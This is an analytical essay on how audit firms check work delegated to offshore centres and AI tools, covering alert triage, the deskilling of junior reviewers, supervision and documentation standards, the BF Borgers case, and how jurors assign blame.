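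Raising the score is the simplest method, and it can increase the number of errors that auditors catch even though the tool flags fewer. Suppose a higher score reduces the tool's detection rate to 75% and its false positive rate to 0.2%. The tool then raises 15 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so about one alert in 14 is true. If auditors with this shorter list wrongly dismiss only 10% of true alerts, they catch 67.5% of errors, compared with 63% before. If they still dismiss 30%, they catch 52.5%. The higher score is worthwhile only if auditors then dismiss fewer than 16% of true alerts, so the firm has to measure that rate.

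A random sample of alerts is useful for estimating how many are true, but it is a poor way to find them. A sample of 100 from the 1,018 would contain fewer than two of the 18 true alerts on average, with about a 15% chance of containing none.

If many of the alerts have the same cause, grouping them looks like the best place to start. Suppose 600 of them come from software that spreads each customer's annual fee over 12 months. Checking ten and clearing the rest would almost certainly miss a single bad entry. It would be much safer to turn the explanation into a rule, such as "one twelfth of the contract price", and have software check all 600 entries against it. Any entry for the wrong amount would stay on the list, but an entry based on a false contract would pass, so the team would need to test the contracts separately.

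It is sensible to rank the remaining alerts by size, because one large error can matter more than 50 small ones. But the team should look for patterns in the small alerts before setting them aside. The nine missing payments in the lift company's revenue test were for only $300 each, and they mattered because they had the same cause.

Planting errors is the most direct way for a firm to find out how many true alerts its auditors dismiss. It could add realistic misstated entries to copies of the alert lists on several audits, then remove them before anyone contacts the audited company or relies on the results. If auditors dismiss 18 of 60 planted entries, the firm has good evidence of a problem, but if they dismiss three, it can be fairly confident that the rate is well below 30%. Knowing that some alerts are planted might also make auditors more careful with the real ones.

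Rechecking a sample of cleared alerts is more realistic but less efficient. If about five true alerts are among roughly 1,005 that auditors have cleared, rechecking 100 at random has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. As with the contracts a tool does not flag, a firm would learn more by combining results from many audits.

None of these methods would find the two misstated entries that the tool never flagged. Li warns that tests of very large datasets may create an illusion that nothing is missing, and a team that has just cleared 1,018 alerts may be especially prone to it. The confirmed errors are the team's best lead to the ones the tool missed. If an alert reveals that revenue was recorded for a month a salesperson had promised free, the team should read that person's other contracts, whether or not the tool flagged them.

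## Keeping reviewers able to recognise errors

Investigating an alert, questioning a tool and reviewing a remote preparer's file all require knowing what an error looks like. Auditors have traditionally learned this by doing routine tests in their first years. Firms now delegate many of those tests, so they may be relying on a skill they have stopped teaching. Some audit partners worry about this, but few people have measured whether it is happening.

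### How delegating a test can weaken its review

A junior who checks 50 lift contracts against the ledger also learns what a normal contract looks like, how customers usually pay and why the company issues credit notes. When they review someone else's test a few years later, they will probably see at once that nine identical differences of $300 look wrong. A reviewer who has never traced a payment has to work this out from general principles, while reading a tidy file with the conclusion "no exceptions".

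Juniors may learn less about errors from routine tests than this example suggests. Most of these tests find little or no misstatement, so juniors probably learn mostly what correct records look like. That is still useful, because people notice an odd entry by comparing it with normal ones.

The loss of experience takes years to appear. Suppose a firm sends all its cash testing offshore in 2026, juniors take three years to become reviewers, and reviewers stay in the role for five years. Until 2029 every reviewer has done cash tests personally, so the firm sees only the savings. From then on, people who have never done a cash test replace a fifth of the reviewers each year, and by 2033 no reviewers with that experience are left.

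Suppose also that the centre gets 10% of items wrong. If reviewers go from catching 60% of these errors to catching 40%, the share of items still wrong after review rises from 4% to 6%, which is 50% more errors. The firm might well blame the centre, even though the centre's work has not changed.

When a firm offshores cash testing, the staff at the offshore centre get the practice, and some of them could become very good reviewers. Nobody gets that practice when software does the testing. But the largest US firms keep the final review onshore, so even when they offshore the testing, the people with the most practice don't make the last check.

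Auditors need to keep the knowledge that lets a reviewer tell a right answer from a wrong one. Some other skills, such as adding long columns by hand, are no longer worth keeping.

### What audit partners told the PCAOB

In December 2024, the PCAOB reported on interviews with 15 audit leaders and 141 engagement partners at six large US firms. Some thought that sending work to service centers kept newer staff from learning basic skills, and that these staff would later have difficulty reviewing the same work. One said the firm's staff would never see cash testing because it happens offshore, and added, "We are going to see the impact of that when they are managers."

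That prediction deserves some weight because it comes from someone who knows the work well. But the PCAOB did not test anyone's skills or report how many interviewees shared the concern. People who learned by doing cash tests may also overestimate how necessary those tests are.

If juniors' skills have declined, offshoring is only one possible cause. Many interviewees said staff were less ready for their work because remote working had weakened the apprenticeship culture. Most said the best way to learn skepticism was to watch others on an audit, which is harder from home. One recalled that when many people were resigning, managers were afraid to give meaningful feedback, so the firm kept staff who were not good at auditing. All this happened while offshore work was growing, so we cannot tell from interviews alone how much each factor contributed.

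Interviewees at one firm said managers and partners were already doing work that juniors used to do, so the audits lost a level of review. In a firm like this, the harm begins before 2033.

Interviewees at three firms valued the centers' standardised work, though they acknowledged that integrating the centers' staff took time. They and the worried partners could both be right. A center might do this year's cash tests better than onshore juniors would have, yet leave the firm with weaker reviewers in five years. An inspection of this year's files would show only the improvement in testing.

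### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which covers when professionals rely on decision aids and how that reliance affects their decisions and skills. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restated the theory's eight propositions and added more detailed ones.

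Four of the propositions concern reliance, which here means making the aid's process and output part of one's own decision. Among people with little or moderate experience, the less experienced rely on an aid more. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, they are familiar with the aid, and its process seems to match an expert's reasoning.

Two more propositions concern the quality of decisions. Among users with less expertise than the aid provides, those who know least are most at risk of making a poor decision, because they may enter the wrong information and cannot tell whether the answer is reasonable. When users are as expert as the aid, relying on it improves their decisions. Arnold and Sutton had in mind an "electronic colleague" with which the expert exchanges views and stays involved. Together, the propositions imply that the people most likely to rely on an aid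 are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

The last two propositions are that continued use of an aid erodes its users' skills and that widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession. Skills can erode because experienced people stop practising or because new people never learn them. Failure to learn is the bigger concern for work that firms used to give to juniors.

According to the extension, this happens because novices put their effort into completing the system's steps instead of thinking about the decision, much as Glover, Prawitt and Spilker argued. They remember superficial features of a case, and they overestimate their knowledge because the answers came easily. A junior who spends a year clearing flags from a lift-contract tool might learn that free periods usually appear on page four, but not why a free period changes revenue. They would then be unprepared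 for a client whose salespeople promise free months by email.

Sutton and colleagues expect a system that lets experts opt out to help at first, but they think the experts will gradually stop taking part and become more like novices. They expect more deskilling when a system hides its reasoning. They also expect novices to think more superficially when a restrictive system leads them through fixed steps.

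Experiments support several of the short-term predictions. In 2005, Hampton set out to test the four propositions about reliance together. He found strong support for three but could not test the fourth, familiarity, because every participant felt very familiar with the aid. In a study of insolvency professionals, an expert system increased bias in novices' decisions and reduced it in experts'. Seow found in 2011 that novices who used a more restrictive aid to assess a company's controls were more likely to miss weaknesses that the aid did not mention.

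The long-term predictions are harder to test. The theory does not specify how much skill people will lose or how long it will take, so any study that finds no loss may have been too short. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to tell when a profession's knowledge has stopped growing. They have spent much of their careers on this theory, so their favourable summary of the evidence calls for some caution.

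### Testing auditors without their usual systems

Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) report the most relevant test in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*. They asked auditors from three international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without their firm's audit software. Auditors whose usual software gave them little decision support listed more of the relevant risks than those whose software gave them more support.

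This is what the theory predicts, and the auditors had about six years' experience on average, according to *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018). But the firms probably also differed in hiring and training. With only three firms, the one giving the least support would have a one-in-three chance of ranking first even if support made no difference. Dowling and colleagues called their study exploratory. It tested recall, and an auditor who cannot list a risk from memory might still recognise it in a file.

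According to Arnold and colleagues, Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared auditors from a firm with highly formalised procedures with auditors from a less formalised one. Both groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but those from the more formalised firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. If the less formalised firm had simply hired better auditors, they might have done better on the simple tasks too, unless those were too easy to show a difference. The study also covered only two firms.

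A 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues is better evidence of cause, though it lasted weeks instead of years. Some novices learned an accounting topic with a knowledge management system that made information easy to find, and others searched printed materials. The system group did better while they had the system. When the researchers later tested both groups without materials, the system group remembered less and performed worse.

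This suggests that searching for an answer is part of how people learn it. It also means a firm cannot judge what its juniors know from work they do with the tool. Asking them may not help much either. In a 2014 study of a large firm's new system, junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they could complete tasks easily, while more experienced auditors doubted that the juniors could manage without the system. By contrast, junior auditors in a 2020 study admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

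### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of skill loss. It examines a northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees that does other companies' bookkeeping. One of the firm's tasks was to record depreciation, the gradual loss of value of things like buildings and machinery. Tax and accounting rules treat depreciation differently, so somebody has to track the difference every year.

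In 2008 the firm bought software that allocated depreciation differences and produced finished tax reports. It worked so well that the accountants stopped questioning it. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general system that did not allocate the differences. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the differences, because the accountants had not realised that the old software did this or that anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier.

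The accountants had left out a step they did not know existed. An audit reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would not notice that the step was missing from a workpaper, however carefully they read it.

The firm's safeguards included an accountant appointed to attend outside training and teach the others, and software that could explain its calculations. The accountants were also legally responsible for clients' records. But they rarely opened the explanations, and one often stopped paying attention during the internal training. Another copied the software's suggested replies when the tax agency asked questions. The accountant who taught the others left soon after the firm withdrew the software, and the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

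The researchers describe this as a set of vicious circles. The software made the work easier and caused no visible problems, so the accountants paid less attention and their skills declined. This made the work harder to do by hand, so they depended on the software more. Managers saw good results and had no obvious reason to enforce the training.

The accountants regained their skills slowly. They worked out the old software's logic from past records and spreadsheets, studied the tax rules and wrote manuals. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

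The researchers relied on 25 interviews with 16 people and did not test anyone's skills. Two of the accountants they interviewed about the loss of skills had joined around the time the software arrived, so they had never fully learned the work. But a colleague with 15 years at the firm was also unsure how to do it by hand.

An audit reviewer's job is to catch the tool's errors, so the reviewer needs the skill while the tool is still in use. The accountants' case was different. It could be argued that the mistake there was withdrawing good software, and that their skills would not have mattered if it had stayed. That may be true for a tool that almost never fails.

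### AI and junior auditors

Evidence on newer AI tools comes mainly from interviews. For *AI Use in Auditing*, a 2025 conference paper, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 13 people at audit firms and one at a professional body. They observed no loss of competence, but thought it might become evident as the tools improved. The firms were fairly confident that they could prevent it by using AI for narrow tasks, keeping it optional and teaching juniors about technology.

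One Big Four partner was less sure. The firm would like to give AI the manual jobs, but auditors need experience of those jobs. If AI did the judgmental work instead, auditors would lose experience of that. The partner also suggested that juniors' repetitive skills could become obsolete without harm, because juniors were learning so many technical skills. But a reviewer can know how to run a contract tool and still be unable to tell whether it has misinterpreted a cancellation clause.

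More than 10,000 people in 14 countries were already using one Big Four firm's AI platform. The firm wanted AI to do the first pass on tests such as those of operating expenses, and an auditor to review the results. Juniors would then be reviewing work they had never done. Seethamraju and Hecimovic also report that firms were counting on auditors to review AI output using skills gained from past manual work. That works for today's managers, but their successors will not have the same experience.

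However, automation may teach junior auditors about errors faster than their old work did. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes interviews with 27 auditors in Canada, where junior staff had moved from entering data to interpreting automated output and analysing exceptions. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounting entries, one entry in 5,000 was misstated, compared with about one in 57 of the entries that triggered an alert. A junior who investigates alerts would therefore see far more real errors than one who works through the same number of unfiltered entries.

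Junior reviewers will learn from those errors only if someone explains which alerts mattered and why. The Canadian auditors also had less time in person with clients and senior colleagues, which limited what they learned on the job. A junior who clears 50 alerts alone and never hears whether those decisions were right could repeat the same mistake more quickly.

In July 2026, the FRC reported a shift away from large numbers of onshore juniors at some British firms. A firm that hires fewer of them will have fewer candidates for reviewer roles later, and will depend more on training each one well. The shift does not show that the remaining juniors are less skilled.

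### Remedies and what they cost

Arnold and colleagues tested whether users could learn from better-designed software. They trained 67 novice insolvency accountants in Australia for three days on re-enacted cases. The accountants decided whether a failing company should close, continue or be sold, with advice from an expert system. One version of the system's screen grouped the relevant facts as experts would, and another listed them alphabetically. The system gave explanations either automatically, at an increasingly advanced level, or only when users asked.

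The researchers measured how closely each person's grouping of 25 concepts matched that of experts. Scores could range from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as strong agreement. These were the averages, with the starting scores worked out from the reported changes:

| Version of the system | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical screen, explanations on request | 0.212 | 0.197 |
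| Alphabetical screen, automatic explanations | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Expert-style screen, explanations on request | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Expert-style screen, automatic explanations | 0.238 | 0.274 |

After adjusting for the starting scores, the researchers found good evidence that the expert-style screen helped and weaker evidence that the automatic explanations did. They could not assign people to versions at random, because firms chose which session to send them to. They also measured how people organised their knowledge, not how many errors those people found. Most of the effort is in development, since someone has to find out how experts think about each task and keep the explanations up to date.

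The trainees who used the plainest version worked through the same cases and got the same kind of feedback, yet their average score did not rise, so practice alone may not be enough. But many trainees said they had learned a lot and found the first cases very simple when they repeated them. Either they learned something the score didn't measure, or they overestimated how much they had learned.

Four other remedies are plausible, but the research on delegation has not shown that any of them preserves auditors' ability to recognise errors.

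**Keeping some routine tests for trainees.** Suppose each junior does three complete cash tests a year, at ten hours each. That is 30 hours, or less than 2% of an 1,800-hour year. If the offshore centre costs $50 an hour less, a firm with 1,000 juniors would give up $1.5 million a year in savings. It could recover some of this by having juniors redo tests the centre has already done, without seeing its results, which would also help check the centre's work. An experienced auditor would need to look into any differences, because the mistake may be the junior's. The main weakness is that many real tests contain no errors to learn from.

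**Practising on seeded errors.** When trainees practise on workpapers with planted errors, the firm can decide how many errors they see and tell them the same day what they missed. The exercises should include plenty of correct workpapers, or trainees will learn to flag everything. Experts need time to write realistic cases, and the firm has to replace the cases once the answers become known. Once the cases are written, a half-day session takes little more than the trainees' time.

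*Trusting the Tool* found that people over-rely on a tool less when they form a view before seeing its answer. This does not show that the practice preserves their skills for years, but it does make them practise. If a junior reads 50 of the 1,000 lift contracts before seeing the tool's answers, at 15 minutes each, it adds 12.5 hours to the audit. When the junior and the tool disagree, someone should go back to the contract, because juniors who treat the tool's answers as correct will learn its mistakes.

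**Rotation.** One firm in the PCAOB's interviews sends onshore staff to meet their colleagues at its service centers, and brings center staff to the United States for a period. It does this to integrate the teams, but onshore juniors could also spend a few weeks at a center doing the tests. The firm would have to pay for travel, and the juniors' own audits would lose continuity. With software, rotation would mean occasionally doing a procedure by hand. The accounting firm's slow recovery suggests that regular practice would take much less effort than relearning the procedure after seven years without it.

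Seeding errors seems the best place to start, because it also measures the skill the firm is trying to protect. Suppose reviewers who learned by hand find 70% of seeded errors and newer reviewers find 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a firm would need results on about 160 errors from each group, such as 16 people reviewing ten errors each. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one person's results are not independent. The firm should collect the first results soon, while it still employs reviewers who learned by hand.

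Those reviewers are usually older and more experienced in other ways, so the comparison would not prove that delegation caused the gap. To test that, the firm could randomly choose which new juniors keep doing some routine tests, then give both groups the same seeded errors when they become reviewers. This would take about three years and require little beyond the juniors' hours. It would also show whether the partner was right to worry about cash testing.

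## Deciding who answers for delegated work

Reviewers in 2033 may never have done a cash test, but they will still sign the workpapers, and a partner will still sign the opinion. American, British and international standards leave little doubt that those people and their firm are responsible, but it is less clear that being responsible makes anyone check the work well.

### Four meanings of accountability

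People use the word "accountability" for at least four things. Legal responsibility determines whom a court or regulator can penalise. The duty to supervise is what someone must do before the audit relies on delegated work. Traceability is the ability to find out later who did what. Personal consequences are the effects on someone's pay, promotion or career.

Suppose nobody had noticed the lift company's nine credit notes, and the company had to restate its revenue two years later. Each kind of accountability could exist on paper and still achieve little:

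| Meaning | In the lift company's audit | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | The firm and the partner answer for the opinion | The firm pays a penalty without learning why the test failed |
| Duty to supervise | The team had to explain the test and review the results | The reviewer only checked that all 50 rows were complete |
| Traceability | The file names the preparer and the reviewer | The file omits the instruction, so the preparer looks careless |
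| Personal consequences | The firm lowers someone's rating | It punishes the preparer for following a bad instruction |

### The duty to supervise

The engagement partner remains responsible for the audit even when others help supervise it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the partner is also responsible for the work of team members from outside the partner's firm. Everyone who supervises must finish reviewing the work before the firm releases its report.

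The standard adds written steps when a different accounting firm does part of the audit. The lead auditor should tell that firm in writing what to do, which risks of misstatement matter and how much error is tolerable. The other firm describes its planned procedures, and the lead auditor decides whether to change them. Afterwards, the other firm confirms in writing that it followed the instructions, or explains where it did not.

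According to the PCAOB, a service center may or may not be a subsidiary of the US audit firm, so these steps will not always apply to offshore work. They are still a sensible model, but they would not have caught the lift company's problem, because the preparer could truthfully have confirmed that they followed every instruction.

*AS 1201* also covers specialists whom the audit firm employs, such as valuers. If a specialist's findings appear to contradict the company's accounts, the team should do more work or ask the specialist to do more. This is better than proposing an adjustment somewhere between the two figures, as many auditors in the loan-loss experiment seem to have done. But the standard defines a specialist as a person, so this step does not automatically apply when the contradictory figure comes from an AI system, although the partner's general duties still apply.

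ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing audit quality, similarly gives the partner overall responsibility for quality. The partner can assign tasks to others but keeps that responsibility, and must be involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether the team's significant judgments and conclusions are appropriate. The partner must also determine whether the team has sufficient and appropriate resources, including technology, and act if it does not. The standard's guidance mentions that automation bias can impair judgment.

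Britain has its own version of this standard. The FRC confirmed in its AI guidance that audit firms and their Responsible Individuals, the people authorised to sign audit reports, remain accountable when they use AI.

### Tracing who did what

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the audit file must show that somebody did the work, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to tell all this from the file. The team must also keep information that contradicts its final conclusions on significant issues, and a team member who disagrees with such a conclusion should record the disagreement.

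Firms now have 14 days after releasing the audit report to assemble the final file, down from 45, according to a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. The shorter period leaves less time to tidy up a file after the fact. The firm has to keep the file for seven years, and anything it adds later needs a date, a name and a reason. If someone later questions whether the team did a test, a spoken explanation is not enough by itself.

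When another office of the firm does part of the work, the office that issues the report must obtain a schedule of the misstatements found in that part, with the nature and cause of each. A firm that already collects these causes could easily do the same for the errors that reviewers correct in a service center's work.

Outsiders can trace much less. For each audit of a listed company, firms file a form with the PCAOB disclosing any other accounting firms that took part. The rules in the Federal Register (2016) also require firms to assign each engagement partner a 10-digit ID number, which investors can use to look up the partner's other audits. Investors cannot see who tested the revenue or which tool they used.

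These rules assume that people do the work. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), some firms said that a team member who uses a generative AI tool is still responsible for the results and the documentation, and that reviewers should be as diligent as with any other work. But an investigator who wants to know why the tool overlooked a cancellation clause needs more than the name of the person responsible. The firm also needs to record the tool's version and keep the documents and prompts the auditor entered, along with the output before anyone edited it.

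### Rules for tools and for firms

The PCAOB has amended two standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic information in an audit. The amendments apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that use the calendar year, the 2026 audits now under way are the first that must comply.

Auditors who use such software to test individual items must investigate the ones it identifies and decide whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit*. A team that gets 1,018 alerts from such a test must therefore investigate them. In *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, warned that auditors who do not investigate properly may miss misstatements. Williams also saw a risk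 that some auditors would avoid useful software because they were unsure whether the old standards allowed it.

The duty to investigate does not cover errors that the software fails to flag. CalCPA points out that the amendments also do not specifically address AI or how a firm governs its tools. Much of the responsibility for testing a tool therefore falls under the standards on firms' own quality systems.

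The international standard for these systems, ISQM 1, has applied since December 2022. A firm has to identify risks to the quality of its audits, respond to them, monitor whether the responses work and evaluate the system every year. It must make its chief executive or managing partner, or the equivalent, ultimately responsible for the system. The standard covers technology as well as people, so a firm that gives its teams an unreliable contract tool has a problem separate from the partner's.

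The American counterpart, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Prickett, 2026). The PCAOB (2025) had postponed it by a year, leaving the older quality control standards in force until then. The PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 in September without moving the date again, and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

Firms will report their annual evaluation on the PCAOB's *Form QC*, which includes a certification by the individuals responsible for the quality system. Named people therefore answer for failures that no single audit partner could have prevented, such as releasing a tool without testing it. The September amendments weaken this accountability a little by letting firms divide certain roles among several people or give them to people outside the firm. Dividing a role can bring in expertise, but it also makes it easier for each person to assume that someone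 else checked the tool.

Two other amendments matter for delegated work. Under one of them, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to evaluate whether others have the same problem only if the deficiency did or could leave an audit without enough evidence or lead to a wrong conclusion. This saves effort when one preparer makes a small mistake. But a tool's error is more likely to recur wherever teams used the same version, so firms should check other audits even when the rule doesn't require it.

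The board also cut the time that firms must keep quality-system records from seven years to five. A firm that keeps a tool's test results only in those records could discard them two years before the workpapers that relied on the tool.

The most disputed amendment removed a requirement that would have made firms auditing more than 100 listed companies appoint at least one independent person to evaluate the firm's main judgments about its own quality system. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that some firms had trouble finding qualified people. Members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group replied that an effective system needs some independent challenge, and that the board had probably overstated the cost.

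The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued that the firm would choose and pay this reviewer and could dismiss them, which would give the reviewer a reason to stay on good terms with the firm. He is right about the incentive, but companies also choose and pay their auditors, and few people think that is a reason to end audits. George Botic, a board member who voted for the amendments as a whole, doubted that the cost was significant for the five firms that audit more than 500 listed companies. A faulty tool at one of these firms could affect the most audits, so keeping the requirement for them would have been a reasonable compromise.

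In March 2026, Board Agenda reported that Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, would also carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality management. This could direct attention to causes of poor audits that inspections of single audits miss, but it also makes it more important that firms are honest about their own failures.

### Blame inside the firm

In the PCAOB's 2024 review of culture at six large US audit firms, inspectors noted that firms had not sufficiently evaluated negative quality events, such as bad inspection results, restatements and breaches of independence rules, or attributed them to individuals. The PCAOB does not report how many of the six had this problem or how many events were involved. Some firms also did their performance evaluations late, so one year's failure counted in the next year's rating.

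When firms disagreed with an inspection finding, they often held nobody accountable for it and took no steps to stop the problem happening again. A firm with good grounds to dispute a finding can still ask what its team would do differently.

A minority of the interviewees at five of the six firms refused to take responsibility for the rise in deficiencies and blamed tougher inspections. The PCAOB rejected this, saying it had always inspected against its own standards. But inspectors can apply the same standards more or less strictly, so this reply is not conclusive. Kramer suspects such a change in strictness occurred when the Big Four's results improved in 2025. Firms that doubt the inspectors would do better to measure their own error rates with seeded errors.

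Firms that trace failures to individuals can still make people worse at their jobs. Most of the engagement partners interviewed at each firm said that the penalties for bad quality events outweighed the rewards for good ones. At one firm, partners said it was easier for a senior manager to become a partner by working only for private companies, because PCAOB inspectors would never see those audits. If a firm's ablest managers avoid its riskiest audits, the consequences for individuals are too strong, or at least badly targeted.

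Delegation makes it harder to decide who is responsible for an error, because several people contribute to most errors. For the lift company's credit notes, one person wrote a vague instruction, another followed it and a third accepted the result. The centre's staff will learn to hide doubtful items if the firm penalises only the preparer, and nobody will correct the instruction if it penalises only the partner. It is usually more useful to ask first what each person could have seen at the time, and to penalise only those who ignored it.

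Individuals below the partner can also face legal penalties. In August 2024 the SEC approved a PCAOB rule under which people can be liable for negligently contributing to a firm's violation (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*). Previously, they had to have acted recklessly. SEC commissioner Peirce (2024) asked whether the change would discourage people from taking quality-control roles or entering the profession. The PCAOB said it did not plan to pursue junior auditors. Peirce's concern seems most serious for the people who certify tools, because one honest mistake could affect hundreds of audits.

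### Signatures without review at BF Borgers

The American audit firm BF Borgers is the clearest recent case of a responsible partner not reviewing the work. The SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate and systemic failures in audits and reviews that companies had included in more than 1,500 filings from January 2021 to June 2023. The case concerned fabricated records, not offshoring or AI.

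According to the SEC's order, staff acting at Borgers's direction copied workpapers from earlier engagements, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The files recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely showed that Borgers and a quality reviewer had approved the work. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024) describes a finding that one staff member applied the sign-offs of the partner, the quality reviewer and the staff auditor within seconds of each other. On many audits, Borgers did not properly instruct the team or review important workpapers, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (2024).

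In this period, 369 clients used the firm's work in their filings, and at least 75% of those filings included work that did not meet PCAOB standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC. They settled without admitting or denying the findings.

It was clear who was responsible, because Borgers was the firm's only audit partner, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024). But he could not have reviewed everything. At 2,000 hours a year, he would have worked about 5,000 hours over the 30 months, or just over three hours per filing. Some filings contained only quarterly reviews, which take less work than audits, but three hours is still very little for instructing a team and reading its work.

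The files also contained the names that the documentation standard requires, but the approvals were false. The timing of the sign-offs, three within seconds, was better evidence of what had happened than the sign-offs themselves. Audit software can record which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, and a firm could compare these records with the approvals. This would catch only the crudest cases, because reviewers could leave documents open while they do something else.

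The case involved deliberate fraud at an unusual firm, so it does not show how common empty sign-offs are. Honest partners who skim a file are probably a more common problem, and their signatures look the same as those of partners who read it carefully.

### How judges and jurors assign blame

Fear of a lawsuit may affect how auditors use a tool, even if few cases reach a verdict. Researchers study this by describing a hypothetical audit failure to people and varying how the auditor worked.

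Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) examined how decision aids affected jurists' views of an audit firm's culpability and liability. They also accounted for the jurists' prior attitudes to auditors, since someone who already distrusts auditors may blame them with or without an aid. In the related 1995 experiment, jurists blamed auditors for not fully using an aid they had, so buying a tool may raise the standard a court holds an auditor to.

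Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked jurors to evaluate an auditor who had either relied on a decision aid or overridden it, and varied how reliable the aid was. The jurors were more lenient towards an auditor who had followed a highly reliable aid than towards one who had overridden it. This leniency is reasonable up to a point, because ignoring a good tool is often careless. But jurors hear only about the overrides that went wrong, since an auditor who was right to override a tool will not be in court.

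This gives auditors a reason to follow a tool they think is mistaken. Suppose an auditor believes with probability q that the tool's answer is wrong, and would suffer r times as much blame for wrongly overriding it as for wrongly following it. Overriding then reduces the expected blame only if

q > r(1 − q), so q > r/(1 + r)

If wrongly accepting the tool's result and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, the auditor should override the tool when it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings twice the blame, the auditor has to be at least 67% sure the tool is wrong, and if it brings four times the blame, at least 80% sure. An auditor who is 60% sure that a contract has a hidden cancellation right might therefore accept the tool's clean result. Firms can reduce this pressure by recording the auditor's reasons at the time of the override, so the auditor has evidence to show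 a court.

Lyubimov, Arnold and Sutton (2013) ran a similar experiment on delegation to people. They looked separately at outsourcing, where another company does the work, and offshoring, where people do it abroad. Their results suggest that sending audit procedures out can increase the damages jurors award. Jurors may see delegation as saving money at investors' expense, even when the staff abroad are competent and the firm reviews their work.

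An experiment by Libby and Witz (2024) indicated that using AI can reduce the suspicion jurors normally feel toward an audit firm with a conflict of interest. Jurors may assume that software has no reason to please the client. Even if they are right, the people who choose its settings and decide which of its findings to pursue work for the same firm and have the same conflict.

These experiments suggest that delegation can raise or lower legal blame depending on what jurors think of the delegate. They are much less useful for predicting the outcome of a real case. A mock juror typically reads a short summary alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and opposing lawyers and then argue with each other. Judges may also respond differently from jurors. Many disputes settle without a trial, as the Borgers case did, and firms then care about what the other side's lawyers expect rather than what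 a jury decides.

Attitudes to technology have also changed since 1993 and 2002, when few jurors had used anything like a modern AI system. Even a perfect prediction of jurors' reactions would not show which method catches more errors, so a firm that designed its audits to please jurors might avoid a good offshore centre and keep a mediocre tool.

### Is a responsible partner enough?

Many people in auditing would say that the existing arrangement already solves the problem, because the partner who signs the opinion risks a career on it and so will make sure that somebody has checked the delegated work properly. This argument depends on the partner having enough time, the competence to recognise errors, access to the evidence and real power to reject the work.

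Time is the easiest to test. A partner who spends 200 hours on a 5,000-hour audit could redo at most 4% of the work, even by doing nothing else, so the partner must rely on others and choose carefully what to check. Some people the PCAOB interviewed said that partners' work-life balance had worsened as their staff's improved, which suggests that many partners have few hours to spare.

Competence varies too. At one of the six firms, leaders believed that the right people were in the right places, but about 41% of the other interviewees raised concerns about the competence of staff and partners or about a general lack of resources. Partners can consult specialists when they know they lack the expertise. The harder case is a partner who does not realise that a step is missing, like the accountants who had forgotten about depreciation differences.

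Under *AS 1215*, the office that issues the report must keep or be able to obtain the records of work done elsewhere. A partner can ask for any lift contract, but rarely knows which of 1,000 to ask for. With an AI tool, the partner may see a certificate stating that the firm approved the tool, but not the miss rates needed to judge how far to trust it.

The power to reject work is probably the weakest of the four. A partner who distrusts a centre's revenue test two days before the deadline needs people and hours to redo it, and has to explain the delay to the client. The firm controls those people and sets the partner's pay. Leaders at four of the six firms named audit quality as the main factor in partners' pay rises and bonuses. Leaders at the other two named the partner's portfolio of business and the complexity of the partner's clients. Partners at those two firms could reasonably doubt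 that their firm would reward them for rejecting a finished test.

None of this means that responsibility should be divided. If a firm could pass part of the blame to a software supplier or an offshore centre, it would have less reason to check their work. Suppose an extra check costs $20,000 per audit and reduces the chance of a failure that would cost $6 million from 1% to 0.5%. The firm's expected saving is

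d × s × (0.01 − 0.005) × $6 million

where s is the share of the loss that the firm bears and d is the chance that anyone discovers the failure. If the firm bears the whole loss and every failure comes to light, it saves $30,000, so the check is worth paying for. If a supplier bears half the loss, the firm saves only $15,000 and would rather skip the check.

A supplier who bears half the loss has more reason to build a better tool, but an audit firm can get much of that benefit by demanding test results and compensation in its contract with the supplier, while remaining fully responsible to investors. Auditors also know their clients and see the clients' contracts, so they are usually better placed than a supplier to notice when a tool does not suit a particular company.

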